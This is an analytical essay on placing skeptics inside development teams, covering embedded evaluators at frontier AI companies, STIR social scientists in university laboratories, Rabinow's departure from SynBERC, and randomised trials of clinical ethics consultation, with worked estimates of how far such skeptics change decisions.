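# Embedding skeptics inside AI development teams and whether it changes outcomes

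## What it means to put a skeptic inside the team, and how to tell whether it matters

An embedded skeptic is someone inside the team or organisation building a project whose job includes doubting it. Research laboratories have taken in social scientists for this purpose, hospitals have put ethicists and pharmacists on their wards, and technology companies have hired ethics teams and people to attack the companies' own products. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models), promised to admit outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. The usual alternative is external review, in which an ethics committee, auditor, regulator or academic critic judges the work from outside. In every case, the main questions are whether the skeptics changed any decisions, whether they stayed independent of the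 people they were questioning, and whether they remained in the role.

### Why move criticism inside

External review usually comes late. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, observed that an ethics committee often first reviews a medical AI tool when clinical trials begin, after the developers have finished significant parts of it. According to Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, outside audits of commercial systems tend to come even later, after deployment, when the harm has already reached users. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside testers often received only the final version of an AI model, shortly before release, although some of the most severe risks may arise long before that, while the company is using the model internally.

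Outsiders also have limited access. Raji and colleagues note that an external auditor can query a finished model and read its outputs, but trade secrecy often covers the training data and the intermediate versions. Some important facts are about the company rather than the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that someone on site can also follow up by questioning the engineers who built a safety system, sitting in on relevant meetings and comparing the written account with daily practice. They concede that a remote reviewer can ask questions too, but with more difficulty, especially where the material is sensitive.

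An insider can see choices as people make them, while it is still easy to change course, but working for the company doesn't guarantee this. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and heard that product teams often came to ethics workers after training a model and just before deploying it.

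### The price

The drawback of embedding skeptics is that they depend on the people they question. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the internal auditors they propose "necessarily share an organizational interest" with whatever they audit. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) adds that an auditor inside a company feels the company's own pressure to lower costs and remove obstacles to a release.

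Capture is the loss of independence that comes from depending on, or identifying with, the people one is supposed to question. The two causes need different remedies. An evaluator who hopes for more work from a developer, or a job there, has a reason to soften findings, and a mandatory waiting period before taking such a job weakens that reason. Even without a financial incentive, a skeptic may come to see the launch date as the team does after a year of shared meetings. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to limit this, but each new evaluator must then learn the developer's systems from scratch, which loses some of the knowledge that justified embedding a skeptic.

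Having someone other than the developer employ the skeptic helps, but it probably isn't enough to make the skeptic independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an alliance of evaluation organisations, asks that developers neither own nor govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and make no payment that depends on its findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's members share donors and personnel, and that some of their people came from the industry. Only the letter's general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts would cover such ties, not its rules on ownership and payment. The ties are a reason to check whether evaluators have softened their findings, but Bak-Coleman's examples of people moving between organisations do not show that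 any have.

### The roles

Writers on auditing usually divide auditors into internal and external, but definitions differ, so the evaluators whom developers have now promised to admit can fall into either group. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an internal auditor as one with some contractual relationship to the organisation under audit, so an evaluator who signs an access agreement is internal. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) limits "internal" to an organisation's own audit team and counts independent third parties as external, which makes the same evaluator external.

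It is more useful to ask separately who employs the skeptic, what the skeptic can see, what decision rights the role carries, and who may publish. Decision rights are what a skeptic can formally do, which may be to advise, delay a step, escalate a concern to someone senior, or block. The table gives the typical arrangement for each role, but real cases differ from it.

| Role | Employer | What the skeptic sees | Decision rights | Who may publish |
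|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded ethicist | Often a university or research project | The project's regular work, ideally from planning onward | Advice; the lead developer usually decides | The ethicist, within confidentiality rules |
| Internal red team | The developer | Systems before and after release | Reports failures; managers decide what to do | The developer |
| In-house ethics or safety team | The developer | Whatever product teams share or bring for review | Mostly advice; sometimes a review that can delay a launch | The developer |
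| Embedded evaluator | An outside body | Internal systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would | Advice and, where the contract allows, escalation | The evaluator, subject to redaction |
| Adversarial collaboration | Each side's own employer | Evidence that the two sides gather together | An equal say over the test | Both sides, usually together |

An embedded ethicist is an ethicist or social scientist who joins a technical project's regular work to raise ethical and social questions. McLennan and colleagues would ideally make this person a dedicated member of the team, and they reject calling in an ethicist only once trouble appears. They also give up any ambition to govern the project, because they think such an ambition would prevent open discussion. They acknowledge that this choice carries a risk, since developers who hold most of the power may make vital decisions without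 thorough ethical thought or use the arrangement to shirk responsibility. They leave open the question of who would pay for the role in industry.

An internal red team is a group of employees assigned to find failures in their own organisation's systems or safety claims. Raji and colleagues describe a version in which testers feed a model inputs designed to make it fail, before launch if possible, and then revise the list of known risks. An in-house ethics or safety team has a wider brief, which can extend to whether the company should build a system at all. Several of the people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed recalled a problem whose right solution was to leave AI out of the feature, but they lacked the authority to require it. One former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to stand up for a team that was holding back somebody else's launch.

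In an embedded assessment, an evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's but is paid by an outside body. The contract matters a great deal, above all the redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from the evaluator's public report. Charnock and colleagues want this right to cover sensitive information but never findings that are merely unfavourable. Other clauses can be just as restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which one evaluator at OpenAI may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless the company formally attests to it or the evaluator can establish it independently.

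Adversarial collaboration is a method in which people who disagree do research together, after agreeing on a test that could count against either side. Nobody holds the job of skeptic, since each side doubts the other.

### Levels of effect

A skeptic can have access to a project, and even publish findings, without changing it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions. It therefore helps to separate four levels at which a skeptic can matter: awareness, deliberation, decisions, and real-world results.

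A slightly extended version of a hypothetical case from Raji and colleagues shows the steps. A company plans a photo booth that takes a picture when a model detects a smile. The auditors, who are the skeptics here, notice that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or younger. If the engineers understand this, the auditors have created awareness. If the engineers then weigh whether the booth will fail older customers and what a remedy would cost, they are deliberating. If they retrain the model on more varied faces, the decision has changed. The result changes only if the camera then responds better to older people's smiles, which someone would have to measure after launch.

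Researchers who study social scientists in laboratories use a similar sequence. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* describes it as starting with assumptions that shape the work unnoticed. A researcher then becomes aware of them and may deliberately change course. The sequence ends with a change in research practice, so it has no equivalent of the fourth level.

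Skeptics' influence can easily stall between levels. The ethics workers in the study by Ali and colleagues mostly found engineers agreeable and eager to help, but still struggled to get recommendations carried out. The same paper cites a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors reported having made recommendations that went unimplemented. One such recommendation is enough to put an auditor in the 80%, so the figure doesn't measure how often advice fails. Even when an organisation faithfully carries out a policy, the policy may be only loosely connected to the outcome it is meant to secure, which sociologists call means-ends decoupling. For example, a company could hold every scheduled fairness review and still release unfair products.

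### Retention

Retention concerns whether the skeptics, and the team or role they hold, are still in place after a conflict or a reorganisation. The person can leave while the role remains, or the role can be cut while the person stays. Dave, as Ali and colleagues call him, had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. A role can also disappear without anyone opposing it. An intern in the same study had three bosses in three months, and a skeptic who works by persuasion loses a good deal of influence each time the people already persuaded move elsewhere.

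A skeptic's long service is a good sign only if there is also evidence that the skeptic changed decisions. A skeptic who has been captured by the team can easily keep the job, while one who forces the company to cancel a dangerous release and then has to leave may have achieved more than a colleague who stayed for ten years.

### Why influence is hard to measure

A skeptic's counterfactual influence consists of the changes that would not have happened without them. It matters most to an organisation deciding whether to embed a skeptic, but the available evidence is badly suited to estimating it.

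The effect of skeptics is hard to measure because willing teams are the ones that invite them. The ethics workers in the interviews engaged most with product teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up entirely on indifferent ones. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who can choose when to commission an outside assessment may likewise do so when they expect a favorable result. This selection inflates the raw count of successes, because receptive teams accept more objections. It also hides how much a skeptic could add, because receptive teams are the most likely to have noticed the problem unaided, and the teams where a skeptic could add most barely appear in the record.

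Successes are also often invisible, because accidents that never happen can't be counted. One interviewee's team needed concrete evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity on its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he saw none while he worked there. Good tactics can also hide the skeptic's part in a success. Another interviewee, Kate, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. When this works, the company will presumably record the result as an improvement in quality.

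Finally, skeptics usually report on their own work. According to one account of the laboratory placements, known as *sociotechnical integration research*, they increased awareness and deliberation and changed practices in over two dozen laboratories, but the programme's founder wrote or co-wrote some of the studies the account cites. Self-reports can also be too pessimistic. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so the picture of thwarted ethics workers, though plausible, comes very largely from the ethics workers themselves.

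### A worked example

In an invented example, an ethicist spends a year with a software team and logs 40 objections. The team changes something after 24 of them, an apparent success rate of 60%. A researcher then shows each change, together with the team's earlier plans, to developers who know the product but not what the ethicist said. They conclude that 15 of the 24 changes would have happened anyway. By this measure, the other 9 of the 40 objections, or 22.5%, had counterfactual influence.

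The answer depends heavily on the developers' judgement. Blinding removes the temptation to flatter or slight the ethicist, but it doesn't prevent hindsight bias, and changes a team has already made tend to look obvious. Suppose the developers therefore dismiss a quarter of the changes the ethicist caused. If they recognised 9, the ethicist caused 12, and the true figure is 12 of 40, or 30%.

Now suppose the developers err the other way, overlooking half-formed plans and so crediting the ethicist with one in six of the changes that were coming anyway. There would then be 18 such changes, with 3 of them counted among the 9, so the ethicist would have caused only 6 and the figure would fall to 15%.

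In general, let f be the share of the ethicist's real changes that the developers wrongly call inevitable, and g the share of inevitable changes that they wrongly credit to the ethicist. The true number of changes the ethicist caused, T, satisfies 9 = (1 − f)T + g(24 − T), so (as long as f and g sum to less than 1)

T = (9 − 24g) / (1 − f − g).

With both errors at once, a quarter and a sixth, T is about 8.6 and the share is about 21.4%. This is very close to the original 22.5%, so an estimate can look stable even when it contains two large mistakes that happen to cancel. Someone who didn't trust the developers at all could say only that the ethicist caused between 0 and 24 changes, or 0% to 60%.

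Even in an accurate count, a reworded warning and a cancelled launch would count equally, and the choices that developers never proposed because they expected the ethicist to object would be missing. The 16 objections that led to no change aren't all failures, as the ethicist was probably wrong about some of them. A dated record of the team's plans, written before the objections arrived, would narrow the range more reliably than asking anyone afterwards what the team had planned.

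## Social scientists placed in research laboratories

The closest evidence from real teams comes from university laboratories. In 2009 Erik Fisher of Arizona State University began sending social scientists and philosophers into laboratories around the world, ideally for 12 weeks at a time, in a project called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Around the same time, the anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett attempted a longer and more demanding partnership with biologists at SynBERC, a US centre for synthetic biology, which tries to make biology a branch of engineering. Most of Fisher's scholars seem to have left on good terms, but Rabinow lost the lead of his programme and later resigned, calling the centre's scientists irresponsible.

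Both projects set out to improve on the Human Genome Project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI. STIR's designers thought ELSI scholars had worked too late and too far from the laboratory to do much about the issues they pointed out. Rabinow and Bennett called their own approach "post-ELSI". *We have never been ELSI researchers* disputes how new this was, arguing that ELSI ethicists had already had to remake their profession to be useful to scientists, as medical ethicists had done for doctors decades earlier.

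### How a STIR placement works

Fisher developed the method during 33 months with an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, including 12 weeks of regular sessions with three graduate researchers. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the work, he did not try to change their decisions, only to make them aware that they could decide differently. One of the three did change several decisions.

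Fisher calls this "midstream modulation". "Midstream" is the stage when researchers are doing the work, after it has been funded and before it affects the public. "Modulation" means adjusting the work little by little as the researchers notice what has been influencing it. The scholar can ask questions, but only the laboratory's own researchers decide whether to change anything.

The main tool, the decision protocol, is a sheet of paper with four boxes. In *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015), Stavrianakis describes filling one in with Giovanni, a postdoctoral researcher, at a laboratory in Basel, Switzerland. Giovanni was improving a process for making the precursor of an antibiotic. Doctors weren't using that class of antibiotic because nobody could produce it cheaply in quantity.

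The *opportunity* box describes a situation that calls for a decision, which here was how to bring the drug to market, and to which market. The *considerations* box lists what bears on the decision. Giovanni mentioned that few drug companies were investing in antibiotics, though he expected them to start once resistance became serious. The *alternatives* box lists the researcher's options. Giovanni could make enough of the drug for clinical trials and use it to attract a pharmaceutical partner, or he could approach cosmetics companies, since the drug also worked against acne. The *outcomes* box records the likely choice and its consequences. A cosmetics partner seemed about as plausible as a pharmaceutical one. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping it would provoke more thought. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large local drug company had hired him.

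Fisher trained his scholars with an example that turned out better. A doctoral student remarked that a material in his experiment was "messy". The laboratory director's design specified only that material, but over several weeks Fisher and the student discussed the reasons for using it and the possible replacements. The student then switched to a material that was better for both the experiment and the environment, which opened a new line of inquiry for the whole laboratory.

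Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein (2020), in *From Affect to Action*, describe what is probably the same episode, a move to a less harmful catalyst for making carbon nanotubes. They quote a researcher who said his project "could have been a whole different thing" if he hadn't kept opening his decisions to discussion. Direct testimony about how a project might have gone without such discussion is rare in this literature, but the researcher was talking to the man who had influenced him.

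### The results of 30 placements

STIR began with ten doctoral students, each assigned to compare two laboratories, and grew to 30 studies in 13 countries. In his report to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded the project, Fisher reported results that match the first three levels of effect fairly well. In 93% of the studies, the laboratory's researchers came to see their work and its social context differently. In 83% they deliberated more about values, and in 66% they made practical adjustments to procedures or research directions.

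The change in awareness often started with staff recognizing that they made decisions at all. Fisher and Guston (2012) write in *STIR*, their annual report on the project, that laboratory staff typically began by denying it. One director told the political scientist Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, a researcher in the same study exclaimed at the end of a protocol session that he had a decision in front of him after all.

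Fisher let the scholars experiment with the protocol, and they used it to very different degrees. He reports adjustments in 90% of the 22 studies that used it, in all of the 11 that used it frequently, and in none of the 8 that did not use it to structure the collaboration. The underlying counts follow from these percentages:

| Use of the protocol | Studies | Studies with practical adjustments |
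|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

Suppose that using the protocol made no difference, so that the ten studies without adjustments were scattered at random among the 30. There are 5,852,925 ways to choose 8 studies out of 30, and only 45 of them take all 8 from those ten. The probability of a split this extreme is therefore

45 / 5,852,925 ≈ 0.0000077,

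or about 8 in a million.

Fisher is most struck that every study with frequent use of the protocol led to adjustments, but this is much weaker evidence. Only two of the 22 studies that used the protocol recorded no adjustment. If frequency made no difference, there would still be about a 24% chance (55 in 231) that both fell in the infrequent group. The data therefore suggest that using the protocol at all goes with recorded changes, but they are very little evidence of whether using it more often helps.

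The figure of 8 in a million also assumes the 30 studies were independent, which they were not. A scholar who disliked the protocol in one laboratory probably disliked it in the next. As a rough worst case, suppose 15 scholars did two studies each and both studies always turned out alike. Four scholars would then have ignored the protocol and five would have recorded no adjustments, and the probability of the same split by chance would be 5 in 1,365, or about 0.4%. This is hundreds of times larger but still small, so luck remains a poor explanation.

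Even if the protocol had no effect, there are better explanations for the gap than luck. Nobody assigned the protocol at random. Scholars with welcoming hosts could meet with them every week, while those with busy hosts could not, and the busy hosts were presumably also less inclined to change their work. That alone would produce a gap, though it's hard to say how large.

Measurement is another problem, because the scholars were reporting on their own work and the protocol also served as their record of it. Dated sheets can show that a researcher planned to use one catalyst in March and another in April, while a scholar relying on casual conversation might miss the change. Some of the difference between 20 of 22 and 0 of 8 could therefore come from note-taking. It probably doesn't all come from that, because scholars who spent weeks looking for changes in eight laboratories would likely have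 noticed one or two without any sheets.

### What the laboratories changed

Even if the protocol did cause the adjustments, many of them had more to do with efficiency than with ethics. Fisher reports that one laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process and that another found a new approach to a failed experiment. Both are real benefits, but a clever colleague in the same laboratory might have prompted them too.

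Other changes were closer to what the funder presumably wanted. Fisher and Guston describe a laboratory where several people started wearing lab coats again after the philosopher Daan Schuurbiers questioned its safety and ethical practices. Another laboratory started a newsletter for patients. A third had been putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste, and one of its researchers dismissed a discussion of this as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped disposing of them that way and called a meeting about whether the material was hazardous, but the group could not settle the question.

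Some cases are hard to classify. A researcher testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates had found nothing in the wet cycle. He switched to the dry cycle after the possibility came up in a protocol session, and those tests were much more revealing. The switch made the experiment more productive, but it also bears on whether people will eat nanoparticles. The 66% figure includes all such changes without separating them by type.

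There is little evidence on whether the changes lasted. A year and a half after Schuurbiers left one laboratory, its director said that some changes had lasted and others had not, and suggested that the lasting ones were related to what the graduate student already wanted from the research. The question of whether laboratories kept the scholars on hardly applies, because STIR placements were planned to last only a few months. However, three of the four participants in Schuurbiers's US study contacted him several times afterwards with observations and requests.

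Nearly all of this research comes from universities. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) noted that few people had examined whether midstream modulation suits industry, where researchers usually have less freedom to change direction.

### Four COVID-19 researchers

The method is still in use. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (2026), which Fisher co-authored, follows early-career researchers on a large German project through 12 weekly protocol sessions, with the same interview before and after. Five started, and one left after five weeks for lack of time.

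The paper's main example is a participant who said at first that every hour spent showing results to the public was an hour lost in the laboratory. By week 2, this person was linking conversations with the public to trust in the results. In week 12, the participant said that the public had responded very kindly, and promised to join the institute's open day. The paper classes the promise as "deliberate modulation", which it defines as a tangible change in practice, but a stated intention is weaker than that. It's also unclear how much the sessions contributed, because the public's kind responses could have changed the participant's mind on their own.

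Two of the other participants went further. One looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and the other started a redistribution of project money within the research group. These are changed decisions, or at least the beginnings of them. But the study has no comparison group, and by the second interview the participants had spent three months learning what interested the interviewer. The study adds some detail on how people's views shift during a placement, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the placement causes the shift.

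### The impasse in Basel

The most serious criticism of STIR came from one of its own ten students. Anthony Stavrianakis had gone to Basel to collaborate, and found scientists who thought ethics didn't concern them because they worked with bacteria and cell-free systems, not stem cells. One of them, Sven, asked him why another team had made a pig that glowed, then answered that they did it because they could and because it was fun. When Stavrianakis asked whether such work, or Sven's own, needed any further justification, Sven said he didn't need one and left the table.

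Stavrianakis accepts that the scientists were reflective. Giovanni fully understood his situation, including the lack of investment in antibiotics and his own need for a stable job. He had moved from a serious problem in global health to acne without any sign of discomfort, and the protocol sheet recorded the move neatly. Stavrianakis concludes that the method reflected the laboratory's work back to the scientists but left no room for the anthropologist to think with them about what the work was for.

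The disagreement came into the open at a project workshop in the summer of 2010. Schuurbiers (whom Stavrianakis calls only Daan) presented cases of what he called second-order reflection, in which scientists question the values behind their research as well as the best way to carry it out. In one, a student chose to clone a mouse gene instead of a human one because the human gene's origin was "a bit ethical". Fisher was not persuaded. He wanted to know whether the thought had stayed with anyone or changed what they did, and told the group, "If there are consequences, I care". Schuurbiers thought Fisher was changing the criteria for success, since reflection on the research system was supposed to count by itself.

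Fisher's demand for practical consequences was reasonable. A scientist who says something thoughtful to a visiting philosopher may not have been influenced in any way that matters, and a programme that counted such remarks as successes could claim success in any laboratory. But the scientists were free to reject any change they disliked, so the demand tends to favour changes that help them do what they already wanted to do. Fisher worried about this too, and told Stavrianakis that the tragedy might be "that we're simply doing the modern project better".

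The episode also gives some reason to doubt the statistics. Stavrianakis writes that he had taken out a blank sheet and switched on his recorder more than a hundred times in Basel, so his study presumably counts as frequent use. If so, it is one of the 11 studies that all recorded practical adjustments, yet the one decision he recounts in detail shows no sign of any. Fisher said at the workshop that he didn't see any second-order reflection in Schuurbiers's cases, but he described those findings as significant in the 2012 annual report. Schuurbiers may well have strengthened his analysis in between, and Fisher had said that the written version convinced him. Still, if the project's leader could change his mind about whether reflection had occurred, the 93% and 83% figures must depend a good deal on who was judging.

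Stavrianakis isn't neutral either. He was also Rabinow's doctoral student, and he judges STIR inadequate by a standard taken from Rabinow and Bennett. They hold that a collaboration is worthwhile if it lets the participants name a problem, or do something, that they could not have from their separate positions, and a better catalyst is not enough to meet that standard.

### Between the armchair and the payroll

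Smolka and colleagues accept that scholars in laboratories tend to end up in one of two bad positions. Either the scientists see them as hostile armchair critics, or the scholars become helpers who no longer criticise anything, which is called co-optation and is close to capture. Smolka and colleagues propose paying attention to "disconcertment", the bodily unease of having one's assumptions contradicted, and treating it as a clue to a difference worth discussing. Each of the three co-authors describes their own placement.

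Mareike Smolka worked with neuroscientists in Caen, France, who were testing whether meditation helps older people age well. Participants watched video clips of suffering inside a brain scanner. Smolka noticed that the most emotional clips showed disabled people and scenes from African and Arab countries, and she said so bluntly. A doctoral student replied that an ethics committee had approved the task and that most participants made no remark about it. She kept raising the matter, and the neuroscientists came to see a possible bias in their measurements. They suggested balancing it with clips from other settings, and intended to allow for such biases in the analysis. Smolka worried for a while that her ethical objection had become a technical one, but later decided that for these scientists the two were the same.

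Alexandra Hausstein was placed with researchers working on molecular-scale 3D manufacturing. They told her that they did basic research and felt no responsibility for its applications, so she limited her questions about outcomes, dropped her jargon and changed her clothes and manner to fit in. Trust grew on both sides. The paper classes this change as deliberate modulation, the same category as Fisher's catalyst. That seems far too generous. A skeptic may need better relations to have influence, but one who gains them by asking fewer awkward questions gives up what made the placement worthwhile.

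When Fisher presented his plans at Colorado, a senior researcher asked how he could rule out "midstream manipulation". Fisher prepared to defend his method, then noticed that the engineers were trying not to laugh, and laughed with them. The question was a joke, but it was also a fair one. Under STIR, the scholar's questions should not introduce the scholar's own values or suggestions.

This rule makes manipulation less likely, but a scholar who follows it strictly is not much of a skeptic. Someone in Basel might have asked Giovanni whether selling a new antibiotic for acne would speed up antibiotic resistance, the problem that made the drug valuable. Under the rule, the scholar can only hope that Giovanni thinks of the question himself. The lab coats came back after Schuurbiers asked critical questions in a presentation, and the neuroscientists discussed their video clips because Smolka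 kept raising the subject. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the more clearly ethical changes came when scholars voiced their own doubts.

Scholars can also change only so much from inside a laboratory. In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, Wynne (2011) argues that reflection in the laboratory may not last or alter the course of innovation unless funders and other outside bodies change as well. His example is the British fight over genetically modified crops, in which protesters destroyed field trials. In 2004 a review for the main public funder of British crop science called for more attention to public concerns and to research on other kinds of crops, and a new funding initiative followed in 2007. No embedded scholar could have altered so many laboratories' agendas. Wynne partly credits social scientists who interpreted the protests for the funder. He was one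 of them, so he has some interest in this account, but his general point is hard to dispute because researchers can't choose projects that nobody will fund.

### SynBERC

SynBERC began in 2006 with funding from a ten-year NSF programme, and from the start the NSF required the centre to include research on the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. The centre called this research "human practices" and made it its fourth main line of research, alongside three in biological engineering.

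Sources differ on what the centre wanted from Rabinow. OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, the programme's own web page, sets the goal of studying how economic, political and cultural forces might shape synthetic biology, and how the field might affect security, health and welfare. It assigns applied research, including security, environmental and health risks, to Kenneth Oye of MIT, and "fundamental" research on ethics and ontology to Rabinow. But Jennifer Gollan's *New York Times* article, which GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011) reproduces, reports that the centre hired Rabinow to evaluate the security and ethical ramifications of its research and report to its top administrators. Either his brief had grown or people at the centre had never agreed on it.

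Rabinow and Bennett questioned the usual division of labour, in which scientists do the science and ethicists comment on it. They wanted both groups to work out together what the problems were. This requires much more from a busy biologist than a weekly conversation about decisions that remain the biologist's own.

Rabinow also said that he had used internal memoranda, published papers and private conversations with Jay Keasling, the centre's director, to recommend practical ways to improve security and disaster preparedness, and that the centre had largely ignored them. He mainly feared that someone could order harmless-looking pieces of DNA from commercial suppliers and assemble them into a dangerous virus, because the suppliers could not tell what the pieces would become once joined.

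In March 2010 the NSF, which funded SynBERC, reported that parts of the security and risk research seemed "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", and that progress would require a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and the centre's strategic director, replaced Rabinow. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until July 2011 and then resigned. Three of his doctoral students, including Stavrianakis, also left their posts at the centre.

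The two sides gave Gollan conflicting accounts of what had gone wrong. Rabinow blamed the scientists' indifference to the society that paid for their work. Keasling said Rabinow had neither communicated what he wanted to do nor done it. Keasling also thought it "kind of far-fetched" that a terrorist would buy customised DNA from a company. The centre said its materials posed no new threat because biologists had used the same kinds of DNA and proteins since the 1970s. Stavrianakis replied that because the know-how was spreading, it was simply untrue to say everything was under control.

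Kevin Costa, the administrative director, gave the most useful account, because it blames both sides. He said the bioscientists were looking to Rabinow to lead the security projects, while Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Costa also complained that Rabinow had never produced a practical handbook that scientists and companies could understand, and that the centre's industrial partners had asked in vain for advice on communicating with the public after a disaster. Rabinow answered that his work wasn't hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

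The public statements can't settle this, but the memoranda would help a great deal. If they contain procedures that a laboratory could have adopted, the NSF's description of the work as observational is unfair and the centre's leaders did ignore their skeptic. If they are mostly anthropological theory, Keasling's position is reasonable. Costa's complaints also suggest a misunderstanding about the role. One might ask a safety officer or a communications department for a handbook and a plan for handling the press, but an anthropologist whose official subject was ethics and ontology might reasonably have expected to do other work.

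Neither side mentions a decision that the centre changed because of Rabinow. He did remain independent, criticising the centre in a national newspaper even though his pay, about $723,000 over five years, came through it. Leadership of the programme then passed from an outsider to a senior member of the centre, who had more authority with the biologists and more reason to want the field to succeed. The funder had pushed for this change because it wanted a more active programme, but the change may also have made the programme less skeptical.

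STIR and Rabinow's project differed too much to show that STIR's gentle approach works and Rabinow's demanding one doesn't. STIR's scholars stayed for weeks, usually dealt with a few junior researchers, and did not need anyone to adopt a security policy. Rabinow stayed for five years and wanted the leaders of a $23 million centre to change how they ran it. STIR's scholars might have met the same resistance if they had asked for as much.

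The role continued after Rabinow left. EBRC (2019), the consortium that succeeded SynBERC, describes a later Policy & Practices group that worked on biosafety and biosecurity, environmental regulation, ownership and sharing, and "community and leadership development". The last of these is closer to supporting the field than to questioning it. Rabinow had warned of danger, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *New Buzz around Biological Hazards* complained that coverage of the dispute dwelt on gossip about his exit and paid little attention to what SynBERC planned to do about safety.

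## Ethicists and pharmacists on hospital wards

Nobody randomly chose which of Fisher's laboratories received regular questioning, so it's hard to say what they would have done without it. Hospital studies offer better comparisons. Researchers in the United States and Taiwan randomly assigned some intensive-care patients to receive an ethics consultation, and a Boston hospital compared a unit where a pharmacist joined the doctors' rounds with one where no pharmacist did. The pharmacist seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the injuries caused by prescribing errors. The evidence on ethicists is much weaker, partly because people disagree about what counts as a successful consultation.

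### What an ethics consultant does

A clinical ethics consultant helps the people around a patient settle a question about values, such as whether to keep a dying man on a ventilator when his children disagree. *Core Competencies 3rd edition for review*, a draft standard from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, says that patients, relatives, clinicians, administrators and other interested parties may ask for a consultation. According to *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a 2019 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, the process usually has at least four steps. Someone describes the case, the participants define the conflict, they discuss the relevant values and norms, and the consultant or group recommends a way forward.

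Ethics consultants rarely have the authority to do more than advise. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) mentions models that let the ethicist decide, but in the two trials that spell out the rules, the ethicist needed a doctor's permission even to advise. In the largest American trial, the treating physician had to agree before the consultation could begin. In the Taiwanese trial, reported in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014), the attending physician could refuse it. Many of these consultants are also hardly embedded, since the same paper cites a survey of 600 US hospitals in which the median hospital held three consultations a year.

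Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has gone much further. Since 2013, it has required an ethics consultation before staff withdraw life support from any patient. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, followed 1,150 such patients up to 2020. For those with neurological illness, the average time between the consultation and the withdrawal fell from 5.0 days to 2.6. The study had no control group, and practice may have been changing anyway. Doctors can't skip the consultation, but the skeptics running it have become part of the procedure they might need to question. The team's leader sometimes acted as the second specialist whom the law requires to confirm that a patient is terminally ill, and team members took part in the withdrawal itself.

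### The trial in seven hospitals

In 2003 *JAMA* published the largest trial of ethics consultation, by Lawrence Schneiderman of the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues. It covered 551 adults in intensive care units (ICUs) at seven US hospitals. Nurses looked for patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values or was about to, such as when the family wanted aggressive care that someone on the team thought futile. A computer then assigned 278 patients to be offered a consultation and 273 to usual care.

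Deaths were somewhat more common in the consultation group, at 63% against 58%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The main result concerned only the patients who died before leaving hospital. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* reports that those in the consultation group spent an average of 8.7 days in hospital, against 11.6 under usual care, and 6.5 days on a ventilator, against 8.2. Schneiderman's team concluded that consultations had reduced treatment that was unlikely to help, without affecting mortality.

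Only 211 of the 278 patients offered a consultation had one, while 77 of the 273 in usual care also had one, because any member of their care team could ask for it. Uday Nanavaty, the critical-care doctor who wrote the Relias Media commentary, thought this made it difficult to credit the consultations with the result. But the researchers counted every patient in the group the computer had assigned them to. Under that rule, crossover usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, so it is not a good reason to doubt that the consultations had one.

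Counting only the patients who died is a more serious problem. Randomisation makes the two full groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that the patients who died in one group resemble those who died in the other. If some consultations led families to stop treatment early for patients who would otherwise have left hospital alive, those patients' short stays would lower the average stay among deaths in the consultation group.

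The trial's own figures suggest that this can't explain everything. At the usual-care death rate, the consultation group would have had about 160 deaths instead of 173. Suppose the 13 extra patients died at once, contributing no hospital days at all. The other 160 would then have averaged

(173 × 8.66) / 160 ≈ 9.4 days,

which is still 2.3 days below the usual-care figure. This assumes that consultations changed the number of deaths only as much as the raw totals suggest. They could have changed who died by more than that, so the calculation is a check on the result and not a proof.

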